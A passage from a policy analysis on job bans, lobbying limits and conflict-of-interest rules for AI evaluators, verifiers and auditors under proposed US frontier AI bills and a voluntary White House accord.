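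It is hard to know how far that applies to AI testers. Lobbying is a natural next career for state legislators, and many would miss that option. An engineer at CAISI probably doesn't want to lobby, so a longer lobbying ban would hardly affect her, but a ban on working at a lab could keep her from taking the best job she is ever offered. The warnings about recruitment are therefore a much stronger argument against job bans for technical staff than against longer limits on lobbying by former ministers.

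Job bans could especially discourage people who come from the labs. If Collin Burns had run CAISI, a ban on joining Anthropic or OpenAI afterwards would have kept him from returning to either of his former employers for a year or two. Doverty argued that government should explain such conflicts when people join, and that the rules should allow for short-term specialists. A researcher who knew the terms in advance could at least decide whether two years in government was worth it.

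Strict rules may also push people into unregistered advice, which is harder to track. The officials and congressional staff who keep their pay low to avoid a one-year ban are clearly planning around the law, but that is different from moving into unregistered advice.

After Congress tightened lobbying law in 2007, the number of registered federal lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 that year to under 12,000 in 2015, according to the campaign finance group OpenSecrets. The drop is consistent with a shift to unregistered advising but doesn't prove it. Some of those who stopped registering presumably left the business, and others may have gone on advising clients. Official records can't be used to separate the two groups, because they don't cover unregistered work. If a shift is likely, that is a reason to combine longer lobbying bans with disclosure of advisers, since a longer ban alone makes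 behind-the-scenes work more attractive.

### Conflict rules in the three frontier AI proposals

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A regulator with those powers could help or hurt a lab far more than CAISI can today, so it would matter more where its staff went to work next.

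Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. The version of July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has detailed rules on their independence:

- A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and loses the licence if a material change compromises that independence.
- Verifiers must report where their money comes from and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.
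- The person in charge of each assessment must certify that the verifier has no conflicts of interest, as regulations will define them.
- In a separate yearly audit, the lab and its auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office adds that the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

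These clauses address financial ties better than later employment. The summary mentions no limit on later jobs, either for verifiers' staff or for the officials who license them. The ordinary federal revolving-door laws would still cover the officials but not verifiers' staff, who would be private employees. Handing evaluation to private firms would therefore take much of the work outside those laws. The regulator could fix this by counting job talks with a lab under assessment as a conflict of interest. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July clauses may change. She released a summary of the new version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

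Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would use independent verifiers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

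The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't mention a limit on evaluators' later jobs, and neither does the SAFE AI sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026). Both accounts are short and could easily leave out such a clause, so either proposal may still have one.

Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act most needs a waiting period before evaluators can join AI labs. Its evaluators would be federal staff, and existing law would not stop a lab from hiring them. Evaluators who work inside a company every day get to know their possible future colleagues, and the company learns which evaluators it wants to hire. The banking rule addresses a similar situation, and Congress could copy it in a paragraph. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which leaves time to decide how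 to pay evaluators during the waiting period.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors may start work well before any of these proposals becomes law. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire them under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring them, but describe no test of the auditors' independence.

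Advocacy groups had asked for more than a voluntary promise, arguing that audits must be both mandatory and independent in a letter to Senate leaders published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups want stricter regulation in general, but their point applies to any voluntary audit. A company that can choose its auditor, limit what the auditor sees and end the contract can avoid an unwelcome report without paying for a favourable one.

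The July version of the FRONTIER Act bans shared financial interests and payment by result, which is a starting point for better terms. The missing rule on career moves could come from accounting law. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at that firm within the previous year. This rule has applied to audits of Anthropic's accounts since the company went public. A version for safety audits could cover the heads of a lab's safety and policy teams.

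However, AI auditors are much scarcer than accountants. It would be reasonable to exclude anyone who still holds a lab's shares, since they could sell those shares. But excluding everyone who had recently worked at any lab might leave the six companies with hardly any qualified people to hire.
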